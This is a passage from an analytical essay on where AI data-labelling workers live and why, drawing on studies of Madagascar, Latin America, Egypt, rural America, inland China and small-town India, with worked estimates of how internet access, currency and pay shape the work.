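The contrast between the countries comes partly from the method, since the researchers recruited Venezuelans through platforms but in Madagascar mostly studied companies. They say that such differences rule out strict comparisons. Latin America also has labelling centres. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang studied one in Buenos Aires that employed people from poor and vulnerable groups, and a similar company in Sofia, Bulgaria. Argentina therefore supplies data work from both offices and homes, so a country's place in the world economy cannot by itself determine where its workers do the work.

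### Why Malagasy data workers sit in offices

French companies began setting up in Madagascar in the early 1990s, first for digital publishing and later for call centres, content moderation and photo editing. The government had created tax-free zones for textile makers in 1989, and digital companies could use them too. The researchers counted 48 digital-service businesses in the zones, 26 with French owners and nine with Malagasy owners. By the time French AI companies needed labelled data, Madagascar already had contractors with computers, managers and trained staff.

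Call-centre work and data labelling are still closely connected in Madagascar. En-Contact's *In Madagascar, call centre activity partly spared by protesters* (2025) lists data labelling and customer support among the services that large French companies buy there. Outsource Accelerator reports that the government's ASAN'AI programme will train 1,300 young people for outsourcing jobs. Konecta, a call-centre company, describes data annotation as a central part of the curriculum. *Madagascar Digital Readiness Assessment* (Mujica, Lordinot and colleagues, 2025) puts information and communications services at 34% of the country's service exports.

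Only about 26% of Malagasy people speak French, but most of the data workers the researchers met were fluent. They need French because French clients manage the work closely, write the instructions and often install their own middle managers, even though a task like outlining a pedestrian doesn't itself require the language. The small time difference also helps. Antananarivo is only one or two hours ahead of Paris, so a French manager can correct a Malagasy team during the working day.

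The high price of home internet only partly explains the offices. During the protests of autumn 2025, some call-centre companies had staff work from home, according to En-Contact, so at least some employees had a usable connection there or could borrow one. Companies presumably keep these employees in the office normally for supervision and confidentiality.

The evidence that these offices are in the capital is fairly consistent but limited. An older Quartz article, *Madagascar's fast internet fuels outsourcing boom*, counted 233 outsourcing companies, mostly in Antananarivo. En-Contact places the French-language customer service teams in "two or three cities". If more than half of the companies are in greater Antananarivo, which has roughly a tenth of Madagascar's population, the area's concentration ratio for companies is above 5. The ratio for employees could be higher or lower, depending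 on where the biggest companies are.

Nobody seems to have counted Madagascar's data workers separately. Zama's *Intelligence artificielle à Madagascar* (2026) summarizes a July 2026 round table where speakers put the whole outsourcing industry at about 200 companies and 15,000 jobs. En-Contact estimates more than 23,500 employees in large customer service centres alone, but says that no precise statistics exist. The researchers describe the data workers they surveyed as urban, which is expected because the fieldwork took place in Antananarivo.

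Innovatiana's *Who are we* describes an exception, a labelling studio in Majunga, a port on the north-west coast. A contractor can evidently serve foreign clients from outside the capital, although Majunga is still a regional city rather than a village.

### Why a currency collapse draws in graduates

Platforms usually pay in dollars, which makes their tasks more attractive when the local currency falls. Suppose a teacher earns 2,000 pesos a month when a dollar costs 10 pesos, so the salary is worth $200. Online tasks in the evenings bring in another $50, a quarter as much. If the dollar rises to 40 pesos and the school raises the salary to 4,000, the salary is worth only $100, and the same tasks bring in half as much as the job. The teacher has the same job and skills as before, and the tasks pay no more in dollars. Everyone else in the country who earns pesos, including engineers and civil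 servants, faces the same change.

In their Latin American study, Tubaro and colleagues compared countries at different stages of such a crisis:

| | Venezuela | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data work is the main source of income | 75% | 31% | 34% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $70 | $83 | $112 |
| Did more than 20 tasks a month | 51% | 19% | 11% |
| Used the earnings for necessities | 68% | 20% | 34% |
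| Used the earnings for savings | 24% | 55% | 34% |

Venezuelans earned the least from data work and depended on it the most. Their $70 was about half of the country's average monthly wage of $138. The Argentine average of $83 was about a seventh of the $614 that a registered employee earned, so most Argentine workers kept their jobs and did data work on the side.

Argentines had a different reason to want dollars. The government restricted purchases of foreign currency at the official rate, and a parallel market developed where dollars cost on average 98% more in 2022. Someone who sold $83 there received as many pesos as someone who sold $164 at the official rate. Many preferred to keep their dollars because inflation was reducing the value of peso savings.

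Poverty does little to explain who becomes a data worker in Venezuela, because about four in five people there are poor. The workers are those who can compete for tasks because they have a computer, some English and the time to learn the tricks. This favours graduates, which helps explain why so many of the Venezuelan respondents had degrees. Tubaro and colleagues call the result a virtual brain drain, in which engineers and scientists stay in the country but do simple tasks for foreign companies.

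Brazil had no comparable collapse, so well-paid Brazilians gained little by labelling pictures for dollars, and the work appealed mainly to disadvantaged people who could use a computer. Almost two in five respondents were unemployed, outside the labour force or in informal jobs, and their average household income was $359 a month, about a third below the study's figure of $524 for the general population. Many were mothers who needed to work from home.

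The averages hide large differences between workers. About a third of the Argentines earned close to nothing, and a few earned a lot. The Brazilian survey was also done later than the others. The 2022 follow-up survey is better evidence for the currency explanation. Fewer people had left the platform in Venezuela, and especially in Argentina, than elsewhere in the region, apparently because they still had a reason to want dollars.

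### Time zones and getting paid

Clients' working hours may also favour some countries. Casilli and colleagues report that Venezuelans sometimes start very early to match the business hours of clients, who are mainly in the United States. More than a quarter of the Brazilian respondents also started early in the morning, which Tubaro and colleagues attribute to tasks appearing on the clients' schedule.

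American office hours can't explain the early starts, however, because Caracas has the same time as New York in summer and is one hour ahead in winter, and São Paulo is only an hour or two ahead. European hours would explain them better, since 9 a.m. in Paris is 3 or 4 a.m. in Caracas. European buyers may matter more than the researchers thought, or people may log on early for other reasons, such as getting to tasks before they run out. In Egypt, the most common working hours were 5 to 9 a.m., before most European offices open. Nearly half of the Egyptian respondents had another job, so many were perhaps working before they left for it. Time zones probably matter more for a supervised team in Antananarivo than for people on open platforms.

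Getting paid is a more serious obstacle. An American can have the money wired to a bank account. One Egyptian told Raymond and colleagues that Clickworker held earnings from Microsoft's task platform for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, where they stayed until the start of the next month. The money then went to a post office card, because the banks no longer dealt with PayPal and the worker had been unable to open a suitable account. In the survey, 120 Egyptians, between a sixth and a fifth of the respondents, had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to collect money platforms owed them.

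Venezuelan and Argentine workers get their pay through cryptocurrencies, virtual wallets and informal money changers. Each intermediary may take a fee, and the worker has to trust them all. Tubaro and colleagues note that relatively privileged people often find it easier to use informal exchange houses.

### From countries to districts

These mechanisms largely explain which countries supply data work and for whom, but they explain much less about where in those countries the workers live. When Venezuela's currency falls, a schoolteacher in a remote town loses as much purchasing power as one in Caracas, and a buyer who posts a task for Venezuelans has no reason to care which of them does it. This mechanism would lead us to expect data workers throughout the country, wherever people have the equipment.

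In Brazil, respondents in the states of Rio de Janeiro and Minas Gerais used the same platform, earned the same currency and had access to the same buyers. Yet Rio had 1.6 times its proportional share of respondents, while Minas Gerais had slightly less than its share. Buyers' choice of Brazil cannot explain this difference, so it must come from something about the two states or about who answered the survey.

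Payment barriers might favour cities if money changers, and people who know how to use them, are mostly there. But many of these transactions happen by phone, and Raymond and colleagues do not report whether Egyptians in the provinces had more trouble getting paid than those in Cairo. They could check this by comparing payment methods across the regions in their survey.

Buyers have more influence over location when they use firms. A French company that hires a contractor in Antananarivo also determines, in effect, which city the employees must live near. But the contractor usually chose the site before the client arrived, probably because it had graduates, French speakers and good connections, which are the advantages that the agglomeration argument emphasizes. Both explanations therefore apply to labelling centres, since buyers choose the country and the contractor, while the concentration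 of skills and services helps determine the city.

### Colonial ties and local wages

Casilli and colleagues mapped the main flows of data work, which run from South-East Asia and India to Europe and the United States, from Africa to Europe, and from Latin America to North America. They connect these flows to colonial history. France once ruled Madagascar, and the United States ruled the Philippines. The Conversation uses Jan Padios's term "colonial recall" for the way former colonies supply business services to countries whose language they learned under colonial rule. Tubaro and colleagues draw on the idea of "data colonialism", which treats extracting data and labour from poorer countries as a continuation of colonial practices.

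Data work does not always follow old colonial ties. Latin American data workers mainly serve the United States, although Spain and Portugal colonized most of the region. Casilli and colleagues call this a "Digital Monroe Doctrine", after the nineteenth-century American policy of keeping European powers out of the region. Egyptian contractors serve clients in China and the Gulf, and some Venezuelans solve captchas for platforms based in Russia. The colonial interpretation is strongest for French-speaking Africa, where the language, the owners and the clients all link the work to France. French business in Madagascar also extends well beyond data work. French companies have 132 subsidiaries there, which employ 39,230 people, according to the French Foreign Ministry (2025).

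Even in Madagascar, colonial history is hard to separate from ordinary business reasons. A company would want French-speaking staff in a nearby time zone regardless of that history, but Malagasy graduates speak French largely because of it. Madagascar's own government, however, chose to create the tax-free zones after independence.

One can reply that workers choose data work because local jobs pay worse. Egyptian respondents averaged $1.22 an hour, compared with $1.01 for Egyptians in general. Casilli and colleagues found that most of the Malagasy employees earned more, and had better social protection, than people in the informal sector. In Brazil, $112 a month for about 15.5 hours a week comes to roughly $1.70 an hour, somewhat above the minimum wage of about $1.35 implied by the study's figures and a 44-hour week. If buyers stopped sending work to these countries, many workers would lose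 their best option.

Comparing hourly pay makes data work look better paid than it is, because workers can't get as many hours as they want. Egyptians earned an average of $59 a month on the platforms, compared with a minimum wage of $147. In Venezuela, according to the study, even the smallest tasks compare well with local wages, but it doesn't give working hours, and average earnings were half the average wage. Malagasy employees had steadier work but earned 96 to 126 euros a month, and about half of that was a performance bonus.

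The reply and the colonial interpretation are also compatible. A job can be the best one available and still pay little because the buyer has most of the power. The disagreement is over why the pay is low. A defender of the buyers would point to low local wages and the number of people who want the work. Tubaro and colleagues argue that buyers also keep pay down by making suppliers compete and by reserving better tasks for richer countries. They cite ILO figures from 2018, in which workers on the same international platforms earned an average of $4.70 an hour in North America and $1.33 in Africa. Part of that gap comes from access to different tasks, so workers' choices cannot explain all of it. But the figures don't show how much of the gap would remain if everyone had access to the same tasks.

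Low wages also can't explain the form the work takes. The Malagasy employees' pay was close to Venezuela's average wage, yet the Malagasy worked in offices for French companies while the Venezuelans worked at home, mainly for American ones.

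## Whether poor rural connections keep people out

If weak rural connections explain why data workers gather in cities, rural people must be much less likely than urban people to have internet access good enough for paid work. In Latin America, urban people would have to be about 2 to 2.6 times as likely to have it. Statistics on internet use are a poor test of this because they count nearly everyone who goes online, including someone who only reads messages on a cousin's phone, which isn't enough access for data work.

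### What data work requires of a connection

Someone who wants to do data work from home needs a suitable device, electricity, and an internet connection that is affordable, fast enough and reliable. Which tasks they can't do depends on which of these they lack.

Without a signal, nobody can work online from home. Villagers could travel to a place with better reception, but few would do that for tasks that pay a few cents and may already be taken when they arrive.

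Where there is a signal, people still have to pay for data. In the least developed countries, the median price of a monthly mobile data package is 6.1% of national income per head (International Telecommunication Union [ITU], 2026), compared with a common affordability target of 2%. Where income per head is $100 a month, the package would cost $6.10. Someone who earns $60 a month from data work would spend about a tenth of it on data, while a beginner who earns $6 in the first month would lose money. The price may therefore deter people from trying the work more than it burdens those who already do it.

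Connection speed matters most when tasks involve large files. Suppose a task pays 2 cents, takes 20 seconds of thought and requires the worker to open a 4-megabyte photograph. At 20 megabits per second, the photograph loads in under two seconds, so the worker can do about 167 tasks an hour and earn $3.33. At 1 megabit per second, loading takes 32 seconds and hourly pay falls to $1.38. Someone sorting short sentences would hardly notice the difference. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025) puts mobile speeds in low-income economies at 30% of those in high-income ones.

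Photographs also use up data. ITU reports that mobile broadband traffic in low-income countries averages 3.4 gigabytes per subscription a month. That is enough for 850 of these photographs, or $17 worth of work, if the worker uses the connection for nothing else.

Interruptions do the most damage to long tasks. Suppose the connection fails at random, once every four hours on average, and the worker loses whatever task is open. The chance of finishing a task that takes *t* hours is then *e* to the power of −*t*/4. The worker would finish a three-minute task 99% of the time, a half-hour task 88% and a two-hour task 61%. Workers with unreliable connections have good reason to stick to short tasks, even when longer ones pay better.

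Many people have a phone but no computer. They can record sentences or take selfies for training face recognition, but drawing an exact outline round a pedestrian is hard on a small touchscreen. Newlands and Lutz (2020) examined this problem in India and the United States in *Crowdwork and the mobile underclass*. The "mobile underclass" are people who can go online only by phone and are at a disadvantage when clients design tasks for computers. Surveys of crowd workers probably understate the problem, because most people whose phones couldn't handle the tasks will have given up or never started. In low-income countries, 43% of people aged 10 and over don't own any mobile phone.

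Casilli and colleagues found that power cuts, slow lines and ageing computers limited the tasks Venezuelans could do and made mistakes more likely. Workers may not be paid for a task with mistakes. Yet Venezuelans had been joining international platforms in large numbers since about 2017. Earlier government campaigns that gave computers to young people and spread digital skills probably helped. Poor infrastructure made the work slower and less profitable for people who had a computer and badly needed dollars, but it did not stop them from doing it.

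### Urban and rural internet use

ITU estimates that 82% of the world's urban residents and 63% of its rural residents use the internet in 2026, a ratio of 1.3. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025) estimated 85% and 58%, a ratio of 1.5. The apparent fall in urban use probably comes from revisions, because ITU updates its earlier estimates each year as new data arrive. Comparing the two editions is therefore not a reliable way to measure how fast the gap is closing.

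The gap is widest in Africa, where 55% of urban residents and 21% of rural residents used the internet in 2025, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. Urban residents were thus 2.6 times as likely to be online. These figures exclude Egypt, which the ITU counts among the Arab States.

If data workers were a random selection of Africa's internet users, urban people's share of data workers would be about 1.5 times their share of the population, because 55% of urban Africans are online, compared with 36% of all Africans. The survey by Datta and colleagues, however, suggested that the capitals of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had around four times their proportional share of online gig workers, or more. Even if everyone in a capital used the internet, it would have only 2.8 times its proportional share of users in a country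 where 36% of people are online (100 ÷ 36).

Connectivity could explain a ratio of four only if the work required something that at most a quarter of the population has. Fixed broadband at home is that scarce in low-income countries, where ITU counted 0.6 subscriptions per 100 people, compared with 39 in high-income countries. Even if each subscription served a household of five, only 3% of people in low-income countries would have fixed broadband at home. Connectivity is therefore a much stronger explanation if data work needs a fixed line and a computer than if a phone is enough.

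### No signal, or a signal that people don't use

The GSMA, the mobile operators' industry association, separates people who live outside network coverage from those who live within it but do not use mobile internet. The second group numbered 3.1 billion in 2024 (GSMA, 2025). The African figures below come from the association's 2026 index, which allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026) summarizes.

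| Share of population | World, 2024 | Africa, 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| Use mobile internet on their own device | 58% | 28% |
| Live within coverage but don't use it | 38% | 64% |
| Live outside coverage | 4% | 8% |

The middle row includes people who borrow a phone or go to an internet café, because the GSMA counts people as online only if they use their own device. This may partly explain why the ITU's figure for Africans online is higher, at 36%.

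The share of Africans living outside network coverage, not counting the Mediterranean countries, fell from about half in 2014 to about a quarter in 2019, according to allAfrica's *Only 9 Percent of Africans Now Remain Outside Internet Coverage* (2026). If the lack of a signal had been the main obstacle to data work, villagers should have started doing it in large numbers during those years. The surveys of data workers don't go back far enough to show whether they did.

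Mobile operators have some interest in this picture, since it makes low internet use look like the result of expensive phones and poor skills rather than missing masts, but the ITU's figures roughly agree with it. It found that 20% of rural Africans had no mobile broadband signal in 2025, and that all the areas without one were rural. Its figures for internet use imply that about 56% of Africans live in rural areas, so about 11% of all Africans would have no signal.

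Coverage explains only a small part of the gap in internet use between urban and rural Africans. If everyone with a signal were equally likely to be online, urban Africans would be 1.25 times as likely as rural ones to use the internet (100 ÷ 80), far less than the actual 2.6. In an extreme example, AfriqueITNews' *Le paradoxe rwandais* (2026) reports 4G coverage of 96% in Rwanda, with only one person in five online.

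Coverage matters more if data work needs a better signal than 3G, the oldest kind of mobile broadband. Only 58% of rural Africans can get 4G or 5G. If tasks required at least 4G, and everyone in African cities could get it, urban people would be 1.7 times as likely as rural people to have the coverage they needed.

In the Americas, 21% of rural people have no mobile broadband signal, about the same as in rural Africa. By the same calculation, urban people in the Americas would be about 1.3 times as likely as rural people to have a signal. Explaining the Latin American survey would take a ratio of 2 to 2.6, which is much higher, although the regional figure includes the United States and Canada. Price, speed, devices or something unrelated to the internet would have to account for the rest.

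### Rural workers on Mechanical Turk

In *The Challenges of Crowd Workers in Rural and Urban America*, Flores-Saviaga, Li and colleagues (2020) asked 421 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk about these obstacles and sorted the workers by postcode. Their most remote category, "super rural", comes from federal rules on ambulance fees and covers the most thinly populated quarter of postcode areas outside towns and cities.

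| | Urban | Other rural | Most remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 290 | 114 | 17 |
| Named infrastructure as a challenge | 26% | 33% | 63% |
| Median hourly pay, as reported by workers | $8 | $7 | $10 |
| Had completed college | 68% | 63% | 44% |
| Median year of joining the platform | 2015 | 2018 | 2018 |

Both rural groups' main infrastructure problem was getting high-speed broadband. Urban workers more often complained of patchy connections when they worked in different parts of the city, and some pointed out that anyone without internet at home could use free wifi in restaurants and libraries.

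The 63% is probably 10 people out of 16, because most of the percentages for the most remote group are multiples of one-sixteenth. With a sample this small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 39% to 82%. Even 39% is well above the urban figure, so the most remote workers probably have more trouble with infrastructure. The difference between 33% and 26% is small enough to be due to chance.

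These percentages are based on respondents' descriptions of the challenges that they and others in their area faced, which the researchers sorted into themes. They don't measure connection quality. One of the most remote workers wrote that the town "barely got decent internet", which made crowd work "an uphill battle for most of them". This worker was apparently describing neighbours, who would not have appeared in the survey if they had given up crowd work.

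The $10 median might suggest that a poor connection does little harm to those who have one. Flores-Saviaga and colleagues think the most remote workers earned more partly because they felt fairly paid and stayed with the platform. They also cite earlier descriptions of rural people as self-reliant and hard-working. But the most remote workers had typically joined three years later than the urban ones, so long experience can't explain their higher earnings.

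Selection is a simpler explanation. Someone earning $3 an hour on a bad rural line may soon quit, while someone earning the same in a city with free wifi may carry on. The survey would then reach only the more successful remote workers, even though the average person who tried the work there had earned less. All 17 had already got online, and the study did not include people who had left the platform.

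Recruitment could have had a similar effect. The researchers emailed rural workers they knew and asked them to pass the survey on, so some respondents may have been friends who shared tips about good tasks. Workers also reported their own pay, and earlier research found that only 4% of Mechanical Turk workers earned more than $7.25 an hour. Compared with that finding, all three groups were either unusually successful or inclined to overstate their pay. In a group of 17, a few such people can move the median by several dollars.

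The survey also cannot show how common crowd work is in the countryside, because the researchers deliberately sought out rural respondents. Rural people made up 31% of the sample, compared with about a fifth of Americans.

### Whether better internet creates online work

The worldwide freelancing study found that regions with more households online had somewhat more jobs, but this doesn't show that the connections brought the jobs. Places with good internet usually have other advantages, and operators tend to build first where they expect the most profit. People may also get better internet because of their work. One of the most remote Mechanical Turk workers said that crowd work had led people to get faster internet.

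In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, Hjort and Poulsen (2019) looked for a cleaner comparison. Undersea cables reached different parts of the African coast at different times around 2010. They made fast internet possible mainly in places near the inland cables that carried traffic from the coast. Hjort and Poulsen compared changes in employment within about 500 metres of an inland cable with changes further away. If employment rose by 5 percentage points near the cables and by 2 points elsewhere, for example, this method would attribute the 3-point difference to fast internet. It assumes that employment would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both kinds of place.

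Hjort and Poulsen used three sets of survey data covering 12 countries and found that fast internet raised employment by between 3% and 13%. Most of the gain was in skilled occupations, though less-educated people benefited too. More new firms opened in South Africa, and manufacturers in Ethiopia became more productive. These results are about employment in general, much of it presumably with local firms. Hjort and Poulsen did not measure online work, and they could have found the same effects even if nobody in Africa did data work for foreign clients.

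In a 2024 comment on the study, the economist David Roodman challenged even the general result. He found that most of the effects did not hold up with alternative coordinates for the survey locations or with reasonable changes to the definition of a place near a cable. Many surveys give only approximate coordinates, which may put a village kilometres from its true position, so they can't reliably distinguish people who live within 500 metres of a cable from people who live two kilometres away.

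Mobile coverage probably matters more to villages than undersea cables do. *The Welfare Effects of Mobile Broadband Internet* (Bahia, Castells and colleagues, 2024) followed Nigerian households as mobile networks expanded. It found that after coverage arrived, households spent more and fewer were poor, mainly because more people, especially women, were working. But this study did not separate platform work from other jobs either, so a trader who uses a phone to find customers would count towards the increase in the same way as a data worker.

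None of these studies examines data work separately. The closest evidence on online work is the American study by Huang and colleagues, in which unemployment raised participation more in counties where residents had better internet connections. This is consistent with poor connections keeping some unemployed people from working online, but better-connected counties may also have differed in ways the study could not fully adjust for.

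Researchers could help to fill the gap by combining records from a platform such as Microworkers, which show when people register and complete tasks, with mobile operators' records of when they upgraded each mast. They could then compare registrations in villages that got an early upgrade with those in similar villages that had not yet had one. Satellite internet would make a less convincing test unless somebody allocated the dishes at random, because households that buy dishes are probably richer or keener to work online.

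Internet outages can show how much existing workers depend on their connections, but not how many other people would start data work if their connections improved. In March 2024, for example, damage to undersea cables near Ivory Coast disrupted the internet in several West African countries. A fall in completed tasks that week would reflect only the work that existing workers couldn't do.

Repeated power cuts over several months would be more informative, since workers might give up altogether. In 2019, the Venezuelan government rationed electricity in most of the country but exempted Caracas. If workers in the provinces left the platforms while those in Caracas stayed, that would be good evidence that unreliable power helps concentrate workers in cities. If workers in the provinces only changed their hours, reliability would matter less than it seems.

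### What a better connection cannot supply

Someone with an excellent connection may still be unaware of crowd-work platforms, struggle with the instructions or have no way to be paid in dollars. People who stress these obstacles doubt that better internet will bring much data work to the countryside. Young online workers are scarce in the smaller cities of the Middle East and North Africa despite fairly good internet coverage, which fits this view.

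Before the work pays, beginners on Mechanical Turk have to learn which tasks are legitimate, which add-on software helps and where workers post reviews of clients. Respondents told Flores-Saviaga and colleagues that the platform also limits how many tasks newcomers can do each day, and that newcomers often lack access to better-paid tasks. Among the most remote workers, 38% named getting started as a challenge, compared with 31% of urban and 24% of other rural workers. These figures don't suggest a general rural disadvantage, because the other rural workers mentioned the problem least and the most remote group was very small.

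Rural people may also miss out on crowd work because they haven't heard of it. In the same survey, 30% of the most remote workers had heard about Mechanical Turk by word of mouth. People can hear about it this way only if they know someone who already does the work, so a village without crowd workers may stay that way for years after it gets good internet. City people are more likely to know someone who has tried it. The rural workers' later start on the platform could reflect slow word of mouth, late broadband or both.

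The connection still matters even though other things do too, but how much a better one would help depends on whether the people who lack it already have everything else they need. Suppose that 400 of a village's 1,000 adults have usable internet and 100 have a computer. If computer owners are no more likely than anyone else to be online, 40 people have both. A new mast that raises the number online to 800 would double the number of potential data workers to 80. But if all 100 computer owners already have usable internet, the same mast would bring another 400 people online without adding any potential data workers.

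Most of the evidence suggests the second case is closer to reality. A separate ITU report on Africa (2025) found that problems with price, digital skills and connection quality disproportionately affect rural communities, women and people with low incomes. In Egypt, the wealthiest households also had by far the most schooling, and the American counties that supplied no online freelancing tended to have both poor connections and little education. Many of the people a new mast would connect therefore lack other things that data work requires. Venezuela is closer to the first case. Many people there had computers and degrees but worked with slow lines and frequent power cuts, so better infrastructure would have helped them immediately.

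Researchers could test this by giving some villages a better connection and others the same connection plus computers and training. If the first group produced almost as many data workers as the second, the connection would have been the main obstacle. Labelling centres in small towns resemble the second treatment, since they can supply all three.

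## Whether data work can be placed in villages and small towns

China and India both have labelling centres far from their biggest cities. If these centres do good work at a reasonable cost, data work does not have to be urban. But it also matters who pays for them and how small a place can support one.

### Why Chinese technology firms sent labelling inland

In *Global data empires*, Wu, Muldoon and Xia (2025) give the fullest account of the Chinese industry. Between July 2019 and January 2024 they studied 11 labelling sites and companies and carried out 192 interviews, more than half with annotators and their supervisors. Firms in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen send labelling to poorer provinces such as Guizhou, Shanxi and Shaanxi, a pattern they call "inland-sourcing". American and European firms send it to poorer countries instead.

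Low wages are part of the reason. Sixth Tone's *Across China, an Unseen Rural Workforce Is Shaping the Future of AI* reports that a labeller earned around 10,000 yuan ($1,400) a month in Hangzhou in 2023, and 4,000 to 5,000 yuan in Qingjian, a poor county in Shaanxi. Office space is also cheaper in Qingjian.

Wu and colleagues found that a firm often pays more to run its own labelling base than to outsource, even after local subsidies. The extra money buys secrecy. One engineer explained that the data a company labels reveal what it plans to develop next. Thousands of strangers could see the data on an open platform, and a contractor may also work for the company's rivals. The researchers add that inland villages have close kinship networks and few outside connections, which they think helps to prevent leaks.

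Chinese law also restricts sending data abroad. Since August 2023, rules on generative AI have required companies to train their annotators and keep labelled data traceable, which is easier in a centre they control. Those rules can't explain why some bases opened years earlier, though firms were already worried about leaks. Language may be another reason to keep the work in China, since few low-income countries have many Chinese speakers. But Wu and colleagues give more weight to security and politics, because people can draw boxes round cars without knowing Chinese.

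Secrecy explains why a company keeps the work in China and in its own centre, but not why it puts that centre in a Guizhou valley instead of a cheap suburb of Hangzhou. Low wages and local governments' willingness to provide the building explain the location better.

### A centre in a resettled community

Sixth Tone's *Behind China's AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers*, an essay by one of Xia's research partners, describes how one of these centres began, evidently the one in Guizhou that Wu and colleagues call Base B. Both accounts use the pseudonym B-Tech for the company.

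As part of its campaign against poverty, the government had moved people from several mountain villages into one new settlement. The residents no longer had land, their old skills were worth little, and young adults were leaving. "We have to keep people here," the community secretary kept saying. In 2018 the community began negotiating with B-Tech, and they reached a deal after several rounds.

The community gave B-Tech the space free for three years, with subsidies to follow, and took responsibility for utilities and the network. B-Tech promised to add jobs gradually. At the community's insistence, it gave priority to "women in difficult circumstances", meaning women who had little schooling, were middle-aged or had children to look after. The local government also paid for a room with surveillance equipment, where workers could handle B-Tech's more confidential data.

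Bases like this usually employ 50 to 100 people. Under their contracts, workers earn 1,500 yuan ($209) a month plus bonuses based on output. The community secretary was often the centre's legal representative, and chose "the young person who had studied best" to manage it. These managers knew when each worker's child came out of school, whose eyes were inflamed and who could stay late. A project manager at a large technology company said the company had spent years developing algorithms to divide up the work, but found that local managers did it more accurately and far more cheaply.

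Orders were irregular. When they ran out, pay became unstable and people left, so the centre had to recruit and train new workers before the next peak. To keep workers available to B-Tech when it had no work for them, local governments paid them 50 yuan ($7) a day to attend training sessions, which were mostly basic labelling drills. Someone who attended for 20 days would have received 1,000 yuan, two-thirds of the base salary. When orders fell sharply, eligible workers could also get up to 500 yuan from a public scheme for poverty-alleviation workshops.

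The essay reports that accuracy at company-owned centres can reach 97% to 98%, better than at most outside contractors. This is weaker evidence for village labelling than it seems, because the academic article attributes the figure to a firm it calls "company M", which was describing its own bases. The researchers did not measure it, and it does not describe the resettled community. Company M may be the "M-Tech" that appears elsewhere in the article, and two of the three M-Tech bases the researchers visited were in Shanghai and Guangdong, on the rich coast. The contractors may also have had different tasks. B-Tech was willing to send its confidential work to Guizhou, which is perhaps better evidence that the villagers did it well.

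### Inland does not always mean rural

B-Tech had six bases by 2021 and planned 17 more. With 50 to 100 workers each, the 23 bases would employ 1,150 to 2,300 people. An expert quoted in Sixth Tone's Qingjian report estimated that China had nearly 2 million labellers, so village bases of this kind can account for only a small part of the industry.

Other inland centres are much larger and more urban. Wu and colleagues visited a contractor in Chongqing, one of China's biggest cities, with more than 500 annotators on four skyscraper floors that the local government provided free. Three of the five company-owned bases they visited were in Shanghai or Guangdong, but they went where they could get access, so the sample is not representative. Friday Harbor (2026), a project hosted at the University of Washington, describes the geography of Chinese data work as a patchwork that includes provincial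 capitals, second-tier cities and county industrial parks.

China's national policy also favours cities. The government first chose seven to pilot data labelling. Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026) lists Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei and Changsha, all provincial capitals, among the seven. The government will add 32 more, for a total of 39, according to Gao's *我国将在32个城市部署第二批数据标注先行先试工作* (2026). A Chinese "city" usually includes counties and farmland as well as the built-up area, so some of the work may still go to small towns.

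The kind of labelling the government wants may make it harder to place data work in villages. The national plan for the industry is NDRC's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2024). Its American translators infer from the wording that the government has in mind a high-tech industry with highly educated staff, rather than a cottage industry of poorly paid annotators. Qiu (2026) reports in *国家数据局：加快推进高质量数据集建设* that the National Data Administration called in November 2026 for more work by experts and more cooperation between people and machines. Resettled villages have few experts such as doctors or accountants.

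The data work centre in Qingjian county belongs to Aidou, a programme that the technology company Ant Group and two charitable foundations brought there in 2019. Earlier anti-poverty projects in pig farming and fruit had mostly failed, but the county already had high-speed internet. Most of the centre's employees had only finished middle school or high school. By 2023, AI systems were taking over simple tasks, the remaining ones had begun to require knowledge of terms from finance and medicine, and some of the least educated workers had left.

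Yang Jianghua, a sociologist whose team studied digital employment in 19 Chinese counties, told Sixth Tone that a small town has at most about 200 people of suitable age and education. The article gives Qingjian's population as over 2 million, probably a misprint for 200,000. If so, a centre with 200 workers would give the county 100 labellers per 100,000 people. China as a whole would have about 140, if the estimate of 2 million labellers nationwide is right. Qingjian's concentration ratio would then be about 0.7, so even with a full centre, the county would have less work than its share of the population.

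### India's small-town offices

In India, mainly private companies have taken data work to villages and small towns, usually for foreign clients. The industry calls this "cloud farming". BBC's *Why AI is being trained in rural India* describes two of the earliest firms. Desicrew, headquartered in Chennai, began in 2005. NextWealth, headquartered in Bengaluru, began in 2008 and has 5,000 employees in 11 offices in smaller towns. Like Madagascar's contractors, both did other outsourced work before AI.

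NextWealth's managing director says that 60% of India's graduates come from small towns, while most IT companies recruit only in the big cities. The company could therefore hire skilled people already in these towns, where graduates had few other employers nearby. Labelling pictures often doesn't require good spoken English, as FiftyTwo's *Human Touch* points out, so the work can go to towns where a call centre would struggle to recruit.

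The firms still keep their head offices in Bengaluru and Chennai, near other technology companies, and the small towns mainly supply staff. K.S. Viswanathan, formerly of the Indian outsourcing industry's trade association, told the BBC that small towns don't always have internet and data centres as good as big cities do, and that foreign clients often assume a small town can't keep their data secure. Chinese companies, by contrast, see an isolated village as good for security. The difference probably comes from ownership more than from the villages themselves, since B-Tech controls its own centre while an Indian contractor has to persuade a client who may never visit.

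Some of the towns are fairly large. The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026), a New York Times report, describes Karur in southern India, which has around 440,000 people. Ravi Rajalingam founded the labelling company Objectways there in 2019 because Karur was his hometown. It now has 2,600 employees, who check video from self-driving cars and household robots, mainly for American clients. Skilled entry-level office jobs pay $210 to $260 a month. Other people record themselves doing housework at home, for $2.50 per hour of usable footage.

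About 600 of the employees work on projects in Coimbatore, a larger city. If the other 2,000 are in Karur, the company employs about 450 people there per 100,000 inhabitants. Even if India had 2 million data workers, the national rate would be only about 140 per 100,000, so this company alone would give Karur more than three times the national rate. A founder's attachment to a hometown can evidently outweigh much of the advantage of locating in a large city. As in Madagascar, a questionnaire on Microworkers would miss these employees.

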